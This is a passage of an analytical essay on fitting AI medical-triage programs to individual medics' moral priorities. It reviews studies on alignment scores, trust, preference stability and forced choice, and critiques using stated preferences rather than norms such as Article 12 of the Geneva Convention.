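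The researchers who hold this view think some standards should take precedence over a person's profile. Cohn and colleagues want medical doctrine and ethical rules to limit how far a program adapts to its user. They warn that a program set to a strong preference for quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority.

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Kitware's Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), includes a scenario that shows why such limits matter. A medic must choose whether to first treat a soldier from her own unit with substantial internal injuries or an enemy with a severe thigh wound. Under the rules of engagement, she must treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. A program with a target of 90 out of 100 for "ingroup bias" (which McVay and colleagues call affiliation focus) treats the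 soldier first, citing his closer affiliation. His injuries might have justified the same choice, but the program imitated its target by relying on a consideration that the rules exclude, and a high alignment score would not reveal this.

The teams are less clear about how much control the person should keep. Kitware wrote in August 2026 that a human must always be able to override an AI system's recommendation in high-stakes settings. This is hard to reconcile with the programme's second-phase aim of delegation without human oversight. A poor match takes up the medic's time and attention if she can override each decision, but it could kill a patient if she can't, so delegation without oversight would need much stronger evidence for the match.

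### Fitting a program to a target

The view also requires that engineers can change a program's default priorities. In another scenario by Adams and colleagues, a bomber is more badly hurt than one of his victims. The baseline program treats the bomber, but a program set to a high focus on moral judgement treats the victim.

Across the researchers' tests, aligned programs had alignment scores 31 per cent higher on average than the baseline's, and did better on most of the individual targets. The score starts from the average attribute value of the options that a program chose and compares it with the target:

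alignment score = 1 − (average value − target value)

On a scale from 0 to 1, a program with a target of 0.9 and an average of 0.7 would score 1.2 under this formula, although the researchers define 1 as perfect alignment. They presumably meant the absolute difference, which gives 0.8. The test shows that engineers can steer a program towards a number they have chosen, but not that the number describes anyone's values.

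McVay and colleagues came closer to testing that by using targets from real participants. Aligned programs also matched these targets significantly better than baseline programs did. The researchers also report that the differences in alignment between aligned and baseline programs were larger than the variation in people's attribute scores. That is encouraging for the engineering, since an adjustment that was tiny compared with the ordinary differences between medics would be of little use. It may also mean that the medics resembled one another fairly closely, in which case one well-chosen target might suit many of them and fitting a program to each person would add less.

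### Results with military medics

The best evidence for the view comes from the same undated slides, which McVay and colleagues prepared for the Military Health System Research Symposium, a US military medical conference. They recruited 75 people: the 52 combat medics, seven emergency medical technicians, six nurses, six physician assistants, three paramedics and one person whose role they did not specify. They analysed data from 64 of these people and do not explain what happened to the other 11.

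Each participant rated aligned, baseline and misaligned programs for trust and made forced choices between decision-makers.

| Measure | Participants | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings, one attribute at a time | 63 | 189 | Correlation with alignment of 0.22 |
| Trust ratings, several attributes at once | 64 | 256 | Correlation with alignment of 0.23 |
| Forced choices, several attributes at once | 64 | 256 | Aligned chosen over baseline 85% of the time |

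The slides give the number of observations for the forced choices but not the number of people. The table is based on the assumption that the same 64 people made four choices each.

The same people can produce both a correlation near 0.2, which sounds weak, and an 85 per cent preference, which sounds overwhelming. Suppose that eight medics rate two programs for trust on a ten-point scale. Each gives the baseline program a different score, from 1 for the most suspicious medic to 8 for the most trusting. Each then rates the aligned program exactly one point higher.

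If the researchers pool all 16 ratings, the correlation between alignment and trust is only about 0.21. Most of the variation in trust comes from some medics being more trusting than others, and alignment accounts for less than 5 per cent. Yet all eight medics would pick the aligned program in a forced choice, because each compares the two programs by her own standard and her general generosity with ratings doesn't affect the result. The choice also doesn't show how small the difference is, since a one-point advantage counts as much as a nine-point one.

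The two figures therefore have different uses. Someone choosing between an aligned and a baseline program for a medic would do well to pick the aligned one. But the program's alignment score is little help in predicting whether the medic will trust it at all, because her general readiness to trust such decision-makers may matter far more.

The odds ratio of 2.75 for the forced choices describes how the odds of a medic choosing the aligned program grow as the match improves. It differs from the overall preference of 85 per cent, which corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of the aligned program. If the aligned programs had seemed more decisive than the baseline to every medic, that alone could have produced an 85 per cent preference, but it would not explain why medics were more likely to choose the aligned program when it matched them better.

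Comparing aligned with misaligned programs would better separate the effect of resemblance from that of general appeal, because engineers set both to a target and only the closeness of the match differs. The slides don't report a percentage for this comparison.

### Comparing 85 per cent with the goal

The medics' preference for the aligned program, 85 per cent, matches the goal Kitware gives for the second phase. A rise from 60 to 85 per cent means that delegators go from choosing the aligned program 1.5 times as often as the baseline to choosing it more than five times as often.

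The result is clearly above 60 per cent, but it is less certain that the programme has reached 85. If all 256 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. They are unlikely to be independent, because a medic who prefers the aligned program once will probably prefer it again. At the extreme, if each medic always chose the same way, there would effectively be only 64 choices. The margin would then be about 9 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 76 to 94 per cent.

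The two percentages are also hard to compare as measures of progress. The preference rate depends on both the aligned program and the baseline, so researchers could raise it by choosing a baseline medics dislike. It depends on the attributes too, and these changed between SoarTech's earlier studies and the work with the 64 medics. The second phase also covers cybersecurity, which McVay and colleagues list as a possible future direction. Their result shows that the programme can reach its target figure in one set of triage scenarios with one group of military medics.

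### Other tests of the same idea

The claim also appears in at least two other publications. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented a four-page paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at a conference of the engineering society IEEE in May 2025. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, whose title states its main finding, appeared in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making that October. Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, who co-wrote the conference paper, are also listed among the primary researchers on McVay and colleagues' slides, and both co-wrote the paper by Hu and colleagues that introduced the triage dataset.

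SoarTech's second study, however, found no significant link between alignment and trust. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, argue that researchers must check whether aligned systems are "actually better and more trusted". The forced choices and trust ratings provide evidence about trust, but a medic could trust an aligned program more even if it treated patients no better.

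The British trial of October 2025 could help show whether the findings hold in another country's forces. Dstl researchers assessed medics at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire on merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and quantity of life. They then used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities matched or differed from the participant's. Participants reviewed the supposed medic's responses and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it, learning only after the exercise that it was an AI.

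Dstl says participants could decline to delegate, which the American forced choices did not allow. The trial is less independent as a test of the method, because the researchers used hardware and methods from DARPA's programme. If the answer to a probe does not reveal what researchers think it does, it could mislead them in Colchester as easily as in Virginia. Dstl's March 2026 account does not include results or the number of participants.

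Dstl also hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners, so that they can triage and treat larger groups more quickly. This benefit doesn't quite follow from the argument about trust, because it would mean fitting a program to one expert and giving it to many people, some with different priorities. If people trust programs that resemble them, the expert's program should appeal most to medics who already think as the expert does. Cohn and colleagues raise a related worry about accountability, since a system that leans towards how one person or a few people decide may depart from accepted standards of care.

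### What would have to be true

The view depends on three claims that researchers can test separately. One is that they can measure a medic's profile. To test this, they could give her two different sets of probes a month apart. Her two profiles should resemble each other more than they resemble any colleague's. If they differ as much as the profiles of two medics do, the researchers have no stable pattern for a program to match.

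The view also implies that a medic's profile carries over to real decisions. Before a field exercise, researchers could use the profile to predict whom she will treat first when medical need does not settle the order. Their predictions should be more accurate than those based only on the patients' injuries and her training. McVay and colleagues report that attribute assessments predicted several kinds of behaviour in virtual reality, which is closer to such a test than a written scenario but still involves no real patients.

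The last claim is that a medic's choice of decision-maker reflects her profile. To test this, researchers could build a program to match each of two medics with opposite priorities, then show both programs to both medics. If the claim is true, each medic should choose the program that matches her, and should still be willing to delegate to it when she could make the decision herself. If both choose the same program, its general appeal explains their choices better than resemblance does.

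This last claim could be false even if the other two are true. A medic might know that she favours her comrades, consistently favour them on the battlefield, and still want to hand the decision to someone who doesn't.

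## The view that people often have no settled preference to find

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often have no settled preference before someone asks for it. In their view, people who face an unfamiliar or painful choice work out an answer when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. The question therefore helps create the preference the researcher records, which psychologists call a constructed preference. This challenges the In the Moment teams' assumption that a medic has her priorities before anyone asks about them.

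The best-known evidence for this view, from 1971, concerned bets. One bet offered a high chance of a small prize, and another a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If they had a fixed ranking of the bets, both answers should have put them in the same order. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

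Most people have more practice with money than any medic has with weighing a comrade against a stranger. A medic may never have asked herself how much of a stranger's chance of survival she would give up for someone in her unit. When she answers a probe, she has to decide in a minute or so, based on the options and details its writer chose.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's argument predicts that answers will differ with the form of the question, so random variation in answers would not prove it. Suppose the medic really does treat a comrade first unless the delay would lower the stranger's chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. Her answers might still imply a limit of 8 points on a tired day and 12 on another, but asking more questions would average out this noise. Now suppose her answers imply a limit of 10 points whenever she chooses between two patients and 25 whenever researchers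 ask her to name the limit herself. More questions would then make each figure more precise without resolving the contradiction between them.

### Asking the same question twenty times

Researchers who survey moral preferences for use in AI seldom ask anyone the same question twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did so up to twenty times in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats.

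The second study gives clearer results, from 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. Three of its repeated pairs were easy, and almost everyone picked the same patient in each. The other three divided people. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. People chose patient A 53 per cent of the time.

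The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that went to the patient she chose more often. Participants were at least 99 per cent stable on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent stable on the hard ones. Individuals varied on the hard pairs, with some giving the same answer every time and others splitting their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

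A person who scores 86 per cent is less consistent than the number suggests. The lowest possible score is 50, and someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59 on average. If a person with a score of 86 answered the question on two occasions, she would contradict herself about 24 per cent of the time. When a survey asks each question only once, researchers cannot tell whether her answer is the one she usually gives.

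Haste does not seem to explain the changes. Stability barely changed when the researchers excluded quick answers, and on the hard pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6). Misclicks are also an unlikely explanation, because a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of differences between the patients also explained little, since one easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did.

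Participants did change their answers more often when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, added up the weights for each patient and compared the totals. On the hard pairs, a wider gap between the totals went with steadier answers, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the weights were estimated partly from the same answers. A person who wavers over a pair will tend to get weights that make the pair look close.

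The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two models predicted the same patient would get the kidney, across every possible pair. They did the same with models of different people and with simulated participants who always applied one fixed rule.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
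| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| A simulated person who never changes | 88% | 89% |

Even the simulated person scored below 100 per cent, because one session provides too few answers to determine a model exactly. Real participants scored 7 to 9 points lower than the simulated person. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next, but random variation around one fixed set of weights would also lower the scores.

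People agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than they agreed with strangers. This would be alarming for anyone who wants to fit a program to an individual, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions. That made them more precise than the single-session models used to compare people with themselves.

These results fit noise at least as well as they fit the constructed-preference argument. A passing mood could tip someone who gives two patients nearly equal weight either way, and someone who is indifferent between them has a stable attitude that produces unstable answers. The 99 per cent stability on easy pairs also shows that people came to the task with some settled preferences.

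Delegation surveys, however, rely on hard cases to tell one medic from another, and people's answers are least reliable in hard cases. Medics may answer more consistently than online volunteers with nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or kidney patients might give different results.

### How people reason aloud

Some of the same researchers later asked people to explain their reasoning. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewers asked what should count, then presented three pairs of patients, including two hard cases from the earlier study. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of those two cases and 12 to 8 on the other.

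Almost everyone mentioned age. Many also counted dependents and time on the waiting list, but they disagreed about criminal records and past drinking. People who counted the same feature often had different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of time spent suffering on dialysis, and others thought whoever had waited longest deserved to go first. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

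Models of moral preference usually reduce all this to a weighted sum. Each patient gets a score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature, such as the number of dependents, and each w is the weight that the person gives it. The patient with the higher score gets the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues used such a sum to identify close calls.

One participant thought it terrible for a child to lose a parent, but did not want to count two bereaved children as worse than one. A weighted sum cannot represent this view because it gives every additional child the same weight.

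Other participants let the weight of one feature depend on another. Two cared about dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in the next because the patients in the first pair seemed closer in other respects. Many ignored small differences and decided on whatever remained. Others added up points, much as the formula does, but could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

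The same problem arises with attributes. A medic who holds a serious crime against a patient but ignores a petty one has no single level of merit focus. Her rule may still be settled, and a more flexible model could fit it. Thresholds and exceptions are therefore evidence against the weighted-sum model, but they don't show that people lack preferences.

The four participants who changed their minds about what should count are better evidence for that claim. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six people were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change their answers. One, who chose a patient because of a dependent, added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

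Keswani and colleagues describe this as a dynamic process of constructing preferences and suggest that some people are inconsistent because they have not yet formed stable ones. They interviewed 20 people once each, so they could not show how common this is. The interviewers' requests for reasons may also have caused some of the changes, but one would expect that if Lichtenstein and Slovic are right.

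### When people may flip a coin

Most of these surveys require an answer, even from someone who would rather not choose. To test how much this matters, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 60 people 15 choices between kidney patients and gave another 62 people the same choices plus the option to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip for 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30 per cent.

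In the group without a coin, the less popular patient in each pair received 17 per cent of the choices. If people hesitated only when two options seemed equal, as researchers often assume, the hesitant answers would have divided evenly and that patient would have received about 23 per cent. Ignoring the coin flips also gives the wrong figure, 11 per cent.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about seven times in ten when they had to choose. Many of them evidently saw a difference between the patients but did not want to choose on that basis. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could.

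This finding is a problem for both sides. People leaned one way before the question forced them to show it, so saying they had no preference at all is too strong. But a researcher who saw only the forced choices would conclude that they wanted to penalise the fourth drink.

People can also flip a coin for different reasons. In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues compared models of the choices made by 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The best model for 29 of them was that they flipped when the patients seemed nearly equal, and for 22 it was that they flipped when both patients had strong claims. A neural network, which offers no explanation, did best for another 30. Each model learned from only 20 answers, so the label for any one person is uncertain, but no single account of hesitation fitted everyone.

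A medic might similarly prefer to treat whichever of two wounded soldiers is nearer. If a probe offers her only "the comrade" or "the stranger", she may pick the comrade on a slight inclination. Her answer then counts as much toward affiliation focus as that of a colleague who would run past a stranger to reach a friend. Defenders of forced choice can rightly reply that somebody has to be treated first on a battlefield, but a real medic can choose the nearest casualty, and the probe gives her no way to report that preference.

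### Leaving out equal treatment

The Moral Machine, the online survey about self-driving crashes, provoked a public argument over the same issue. Respondents had to choose which group to save. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format had produced some of the survey's more troubling results, such as a preference for saving women over men.

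In a simpler survey, 2,352 people in Britain and the United States each received one of two versions at random. In one, participants had to say which group a car should save. The other also let them say that the car should treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

Both figures can be accurate, because a forced choice gives a weak preference the same weight as a strong one. Only 2.1 per cent of the second group wanted the car to take gender into account. If the groups were otherwise alike, then even if all of those people favoured women, about 86 of the 88 percentage points in the first group must have come from people who would have chosen equality if they could.

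Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the new "treat equally" option had an unfair advantage because, unlike the other two, it did not mention killing. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy, but fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second study they reworded the option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6 per cent still wanted it to ignore gender. But on half of the questions, as Awad and colleagues noted, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, a large effect for a change of wording.

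Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from Moral Machine users who, after 13 dilemmas, could adjust nine sliders to show how much each consideration should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. The strong preferences from the dilemmas, including those for saving more lives and younger people, also appeared in the slider responses of 585,531 users. Where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, as with gender, the most common slider position was the midpoint. The only clear conflict was over social status. People had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas, but they used the sliders to say that status should make no difference.

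The sliders make it hard to dismiss the Moral Machine's results as a product of its format. But each slider began at an estimate of the user's preference based on earlier answers, and people often stay close to a starting point, so the sliders are not a neutral check. The results on age also still conflict, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, whereas slider users favoured the young. The form of the question may not be the only cause, because the two groups of participants also differed. Awad and colleagues allow that the methods might be picking up "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified".

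Bigman and Gray's last study came closest to a delegation survey. They asked 993 people which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's choices depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at risk, while the second car's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Nearly 90 per cent chose the first car. A program fitted to people's forced choices would have resembled the second.

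### Which replies answer the objection

One way to handle inconsistent answers is to use distributions in place of single scores, as Cohn and colleagues do. A distribution keeps the spread in a medic's answers, but it doesn't show whether she varies for good reasons or at random. An algorithm could match her distribution perfectly by reproducing her indecision, and who waits would still matter to the patients even if it didn't matter to her. A distribution also doesn't help if its shape depends on how researchers ask the question.

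Letting people abstain corrects a fault in the forced-choice format. It also partly answers the deeper claim, because people can report that they have no preference they want to act on. How many do so seems to depend on the details. Johnston and colleagues' participants chose between hospital policies and said they were indifferent on only 9 per cent of questions. McElfresh and colleagues' participants chose between patients and flipped a coin on 30 per cent. The studies differed in both the choice and the way to abstain, so the question helps to shape abstentions as well as other answers.

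Johnston and colleagues also used a method that tolerates contradictions. It assumes that each person has fixed weights and that her answers reflect them with some error. If she prefers policy 1 to policy 2, the method keeps every set of weights u for which

u · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ −ε

where x₁ and x₂ are the policies' features and ε is an allowance for error. The total allowance over all the questions has a limit.

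Suppose only lives saved and fairness matter, with weights w and 1 − w. Policy 1 is better by 0.3 on lives and worse by 0.2 on fairness. If she prefers policy 1 and the method makes no allowance for error, w must be at least 0.4. With an allowance of 0.1, w need only be at least 0.2. The allowance means her answer rules out fewer weights, so one mistaken answer is less likely to exclude her true weights. The method then finds each policy's worst result under the remaining weights and recommends the policy whose worst result is best.

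Participants tended to prefer the method's recommendations to those based on randomly chosen questions, so their earlier answers evidently contained some information about what they would want later. But this was only a few minutes later, since the whole survey took 6.5 minutes on average. The method handles noise in people's answers, but it assumes there are fixed weights to find, so it cannot refute the deeper claim that people often have no settled preference.

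To answer the deeper claim, researchers would need to show that different kinds of question give the same result, as the sliders and dilemmas did for most of the Moral Machine's considerations. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people both to choose between two patients and to fill in a missing detail that would make two patients' claims equal. Earlier research on economic preferences found that these tasks can produce different answers. In the medic's case, researchers could use a set of forced choices to infer how much risk to a stranger she would accept for a comrade, then ask her to state that limit directly. If the two limits agreed, and still agreed a month later, it would be hard to argue that the questions had created them.

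Keswani and colleagues also propose adding short discussions to surveys, so that people can work through their reasons before a model learns from their answers. The proposal treats some preferences as constructed and is meant to help people construct them well. A medic who had talked through what she owes her unit might give steadier answers. Her profile would describe a view she had formed with the researchers' help, and the researchers would need to check whether a different discussion would have led her to a different view.

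## The view that stated preferences are the wrong standard

Suppose these discussions work, and the medic's answers stay the same however researchers ask. The researchers now know that she wants comrades treated first even when a stranger is somewhat worse hurt, and they can build a program that does the same. Some critics would still object that the army has only learned what she would do, and still has to decide whether a machine should do it.

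AI researchers often overlook that decision because they treat preferences and values as the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes the same assumption behind most widely used AI systems (IEAI 2026). Turek listed risk tolerance, rule following, expertise and human values together as things engineers could encode in an algorithm. But a medic's tolerance for risk is only a fact about her, and it gives her patients no reason to accept the risk.

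### Loyalty and blame under the Geneva Convention

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to set the order in which the wounded are treated. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in its legal casebook that nationality is not such a reason. Belonging to the medic's own unit isn't one either, and she must follow the rule even if all her colleagues share her loyalty to the unit.

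The rule does not settle the case of the two soldiers with comparable injuries, because no medical reason favours either of them. But the probes for affiliation focus mostly set loyalty against medical need, so a medic earns a high score by repeatedly choosing what Article 12 rules out. If an army gives fifty units a program that faithfully copies her, the program will repeat her breach in all of them.

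Merit focus raises the same problem. A soldier who caused an explosion through carelessness has the same claim to treatment under Article 12 as the people he injured. The instruction for high moral desert in *ALIGN* favours rescuers, but it also allows the model to withhold resources from people hurt during "nefarious activities" or through personal neglect. On a battlefield, this could have the same effect as ranking patients by nationality. A medic whose unit has just been ambushed will probably hold the ambushers responsible, so a program with her merit focus might put every wounded enemy last even if its target for affiliation focus were zero.

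Judging blame also requires facts that a medic seldom has. Readers of a written scenario can be told that one patient is a thief, but a medic at the roadside might have only a bystander's word for it, and the patient may be unable to give his side.

Hu and colleagues' high-fairness instruction is close to what the Convention requires, but they also wrote a low-fairness one. *DecisionFlow* (2025) has both settings too, and describes the low one as criteria that reflect the "unique demands and ethical considerations" of military medicine. A reader could easily miss that this means favouritism. Researchers need both settings to test whether a model is adjustable. Carrying them over into a working system would be dangerous, because a model's alignment score is as high for closely matching an unlawful target as for closely matching a lawful one.

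The German ethics commission on automated driving said that a car must not weigh people's personal features, such as age, in an unavoidable accident, whereas most Moral Machine respondents preferred to spare the young. If the commission was right that age gives nobody a weaker claim to be spared, another million responses would not change that, though they would give a more precise estimate of how many people disagree.

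The commission only proposed guidelines, whereas states have bound themselves to the Geneva Conventions. But the objection doesn't depend on every such rule being correct. The ethicists who defend putting one's own soldiers first may be right, but their case would rest on what physicians owe their comrades or on the needs of the mission, and a survey showing that medics like to favour comrades would add little to it.

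### The person who answers and the person who waits

A delegation survey measures the preferences of the person who hands over the decision. McVay and colleagues, for example, asked medics which program they would trust. They did not ask which one the medics would want if they were wounded themselves, although a patient has more at stake than a medic because he may die if he has to wait.

People's answers can depend on the perspective they answer from. For *What Should AI See?* (2022), Chan, Dardashti and colleagues asked the public how serious it would be for a self-driving car's vision system to mistake, say, a person for the road. They collected 5,045 answers between June 2019 and November 2020. Answers given from a passenger's perspective differed significantly from those given from the perspective of someone outside the car. The choice of which group's answers to build into the system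 affected how reliably it would detect pedestrians at a distance critical for safety. A carmaker that surveyed only its customers could therefore build a system that reflects passengers' views about the safety of people outside the car.

One way to correct for position is to ask people to imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the philosophical critique that bears most directly on delegation surveys, includes the economist John Harsanyi's version of this idea. He reasoned that an impartial judge should assume an equal chance of becoming any of the people affected.

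In one hypothetical case, waiting for treatment would lower a comrade's chance of survival by 5 percentage points and a stranger's by 40. A medic who expects to be the comrade has a selfish reason to want the comrade treated first. If she is equally likely to be either man, treating the comrade first lowers her own chance of survival by 20 points on average, and treating the stranger first lowers it by 2.5. She would then want the stranger treated first, however loyal she is. Alongside the usual probes, researchers could ask medics whom they would want treated first if they were equally likely to be either man. The answers would still be preferences, but about a rule the medics might have to live under as patients.

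Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not think designers should add up everyone's preferences with equal weight. They suggest that the people a system could harm most directly may deserve more say, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. Where people disagree sharply, designers might give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. In triage, this would give former casualties a larger role than the surveys have given them.

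Medics do have a stake of their own. *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems*, an article in *Military Medicine*, calls for research on whether decision support could reduce moral injury, the lasting distress people may feel after taking part in something they believe is wrong. A medic might suffer less if the program that took over her patients made choices she could defend. That is a good reason to consult her, but the stranger could reasonably reply that his life is at stake.

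Engineers and researchers also influence the outcome, because they decide which attributes to measure. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues compared 175 AI practitioners with a representative sample of 743 Americans in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). On average, the practitioners rated ethical values for AI as less important than the public did. They prioritized fairness more often, while the public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. The public might therefore draw up a different list of attributes, although that would not make the list correct. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but can't replace ethical reasoning.

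### Preferences that might not survive reflection

Two medics might both leave wounded enemies until last for different reasons. One mistakenly believes they often carry hidden grenades, and would treat them in order of need if she knew someone had searched them. The other knows they have been searched and leaves them until last out of hatred. Both medics could have the same attribute profile. Depending on which medic it copied, a program would preserve a factual mistake or a prejudice.

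A natural remedy is to use the preferences each medic would have if she knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution. It would work for the first medic, because someone could tell her about the search. The second already has the facts. She might change her mind after reflection, but researchers would have to predict that change, and their prediction would be harder to check than her actual answers.

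Her values may also change without her learning anything. After six months in a unit that despises the enemy, she might become harsher, and after a year at home she might soften again. Neither set of preferences is necessarily better informed. If researchers choose the gentler set, they are using some standard other than her preferences, and they need to say what it is.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the standard should come from the job an AI system does. They argue that people form preferences from their values, social norms and reasons for acting. A medic may want to treat a comrade first because of a promise, a feeling of loyalty or a belief about what unit medics are for. Her preference is evidence about those reasons, but it doesn't show whether they are good.

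Checking that a person's preferences are consistent doesn't show that they are acceptable. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, only sets conditions for how a person's preferences must fit together, and a medic who always treats enemies last may satisfy all of them. Her preferences can also change over time and between situations, so a program that matches them needs some further standard for choosing which ones to follow.

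Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore conclude that designers should align a system with norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and by the same reasoning a triage program should follow the standards of good triage. They argue that chatbot developers already do something similar. Developers who pay people to compare two answers usually ask which is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the rater would enjoy more. The developers use these ratings to learn a standard, though they call this learning from human preferences.

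If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, DARPA's analogy with medical imaging would hold again. Medics' answers could be useful as fallible evidence about what good triage requires, just as radiologists' outlines are useful as fallible evidence in imaging. Researchers would then want to know why a medic gave an answer, and would discount it if her reason was bad.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom a system affects to negotiate its norms and settle on standards that nobody could reasonably reject. They expect this to be easier than getting everyone to agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes. The Geneva Conventions lend this some support, since states that might one day fight each other agreed on how to treat the wounded before they knew whose soldiers would need the protection.

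They do allow that matching preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, in which people can readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They also see little harm in people running systems with different values if the effects on others are small. Neither exception covers triage, which is a narrow task but involves painful moral conflicts and affects almost entirely other people.

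The proposal is weakest where the norms of a role are vague. "Treat by medical need" does not settle how a medic should compare a small chance of saving a life with a near-certain chance of saving a leg. Where people have not agreed on an answer, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms those people would agree on if they negotiated. But two conscientious designers could disagree about what those norms would be. In the Moment began with this difficulty, since medics with the same training and professional duties still disagree.

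### Where the rules run out

Defenders of matching can reply that patients already depend on the priorities of whoever reaches them first, because law and medicine leave medics discretion that they have to use somehow. This reply is strongest for two of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues measure: when to leave a patient to search for others, and how much danger to accept to reach one. Article 12 does not specify either. Copying a medic on these points would not make a program put one patient ahead of another because of his unit or conduct.

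Medics also have discretion when two patients have equally urgent needs, but the army doesn't have to let an individual's loyalties decide. It could tell medics to treat the nearest patient or to draw lots, much as many participants in McElfresh and colleagues' study chose to flip a coin. Either rule would also express a value, roughly that equal need deserves an equal chance, and the army could explain it in advance to anyone who might be wounded.

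A second reply is that measurement exposes priorities that would otherwise stay hidden. A medic who treats a comrade first can usually cite the comrade's injuries as the reason. With a program, researchers can swap the patients' units and see whether its choice changes. An officer who wanted the program to favour his own side would also have to set a target, which leaves a record that others can question. These are strong reasons to measure priorities, but they also apply to priorities an army wants to discourage, such as a readiness to leave enemies untreated, so they don't show that a program should imitate what researchers find.

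Designers can also refuse to use certain targets, and Cohn and colleagues propose basing such limits on medical doctrine. But banning high targets for affiliation focus would not be enough, because in Kitware's method the program picks the option whose rating is closest to the target. Suppose the comrade is now the more badly hurt of two soldiers, and the language model rates treating him first at 0.6 for affiliation focus and treating the stranger first at 0.1. A program with a target of zero treats the stranger first, although the comrade needs help more urgently. A low target does not guarantee that the program will ignore affiliation, as an impartial medic would.

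A safer design would rank patients by medical urgency and use the medic's profile only to break ties. The designers would have to decide what counts as a tie and justify the threshold. If they ignored differences of up to 2 percentage points in the chance of survival, the medic's loyalty could still reduce a stranger's chance by up to 2 points. They would also need new probes, since the current ones mainly show what she does when loyalty and medical need conflict. Someone who would never make a worse-hurt stranger wait might still favour comrades in every tie. Aligned and baseline programs would also differ less often because they would follow the same ranking, so matching could achieve less.

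The reply that critics find hardest to escape is that a program without a personal profile has values too. Chan and colleagues give an example from computer vision. A system estimates a 60 per cent chance that part of an image shows the street and a 40 per cent chance that it shows a dog. The usual rule is to choose the likelier answer, the street. Now suppose it is twice as bad to mistake a dog for the street as to mistake the street for a dog. The expected costs are

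cost of answering "street" = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

cost of answering "dog" = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

so the system should answer "dog". The usual rule looks neutral, but it amounts to treating every mistake as equally serious, and few people would accept that if one of the mistakes meant driving into a pedestrian.

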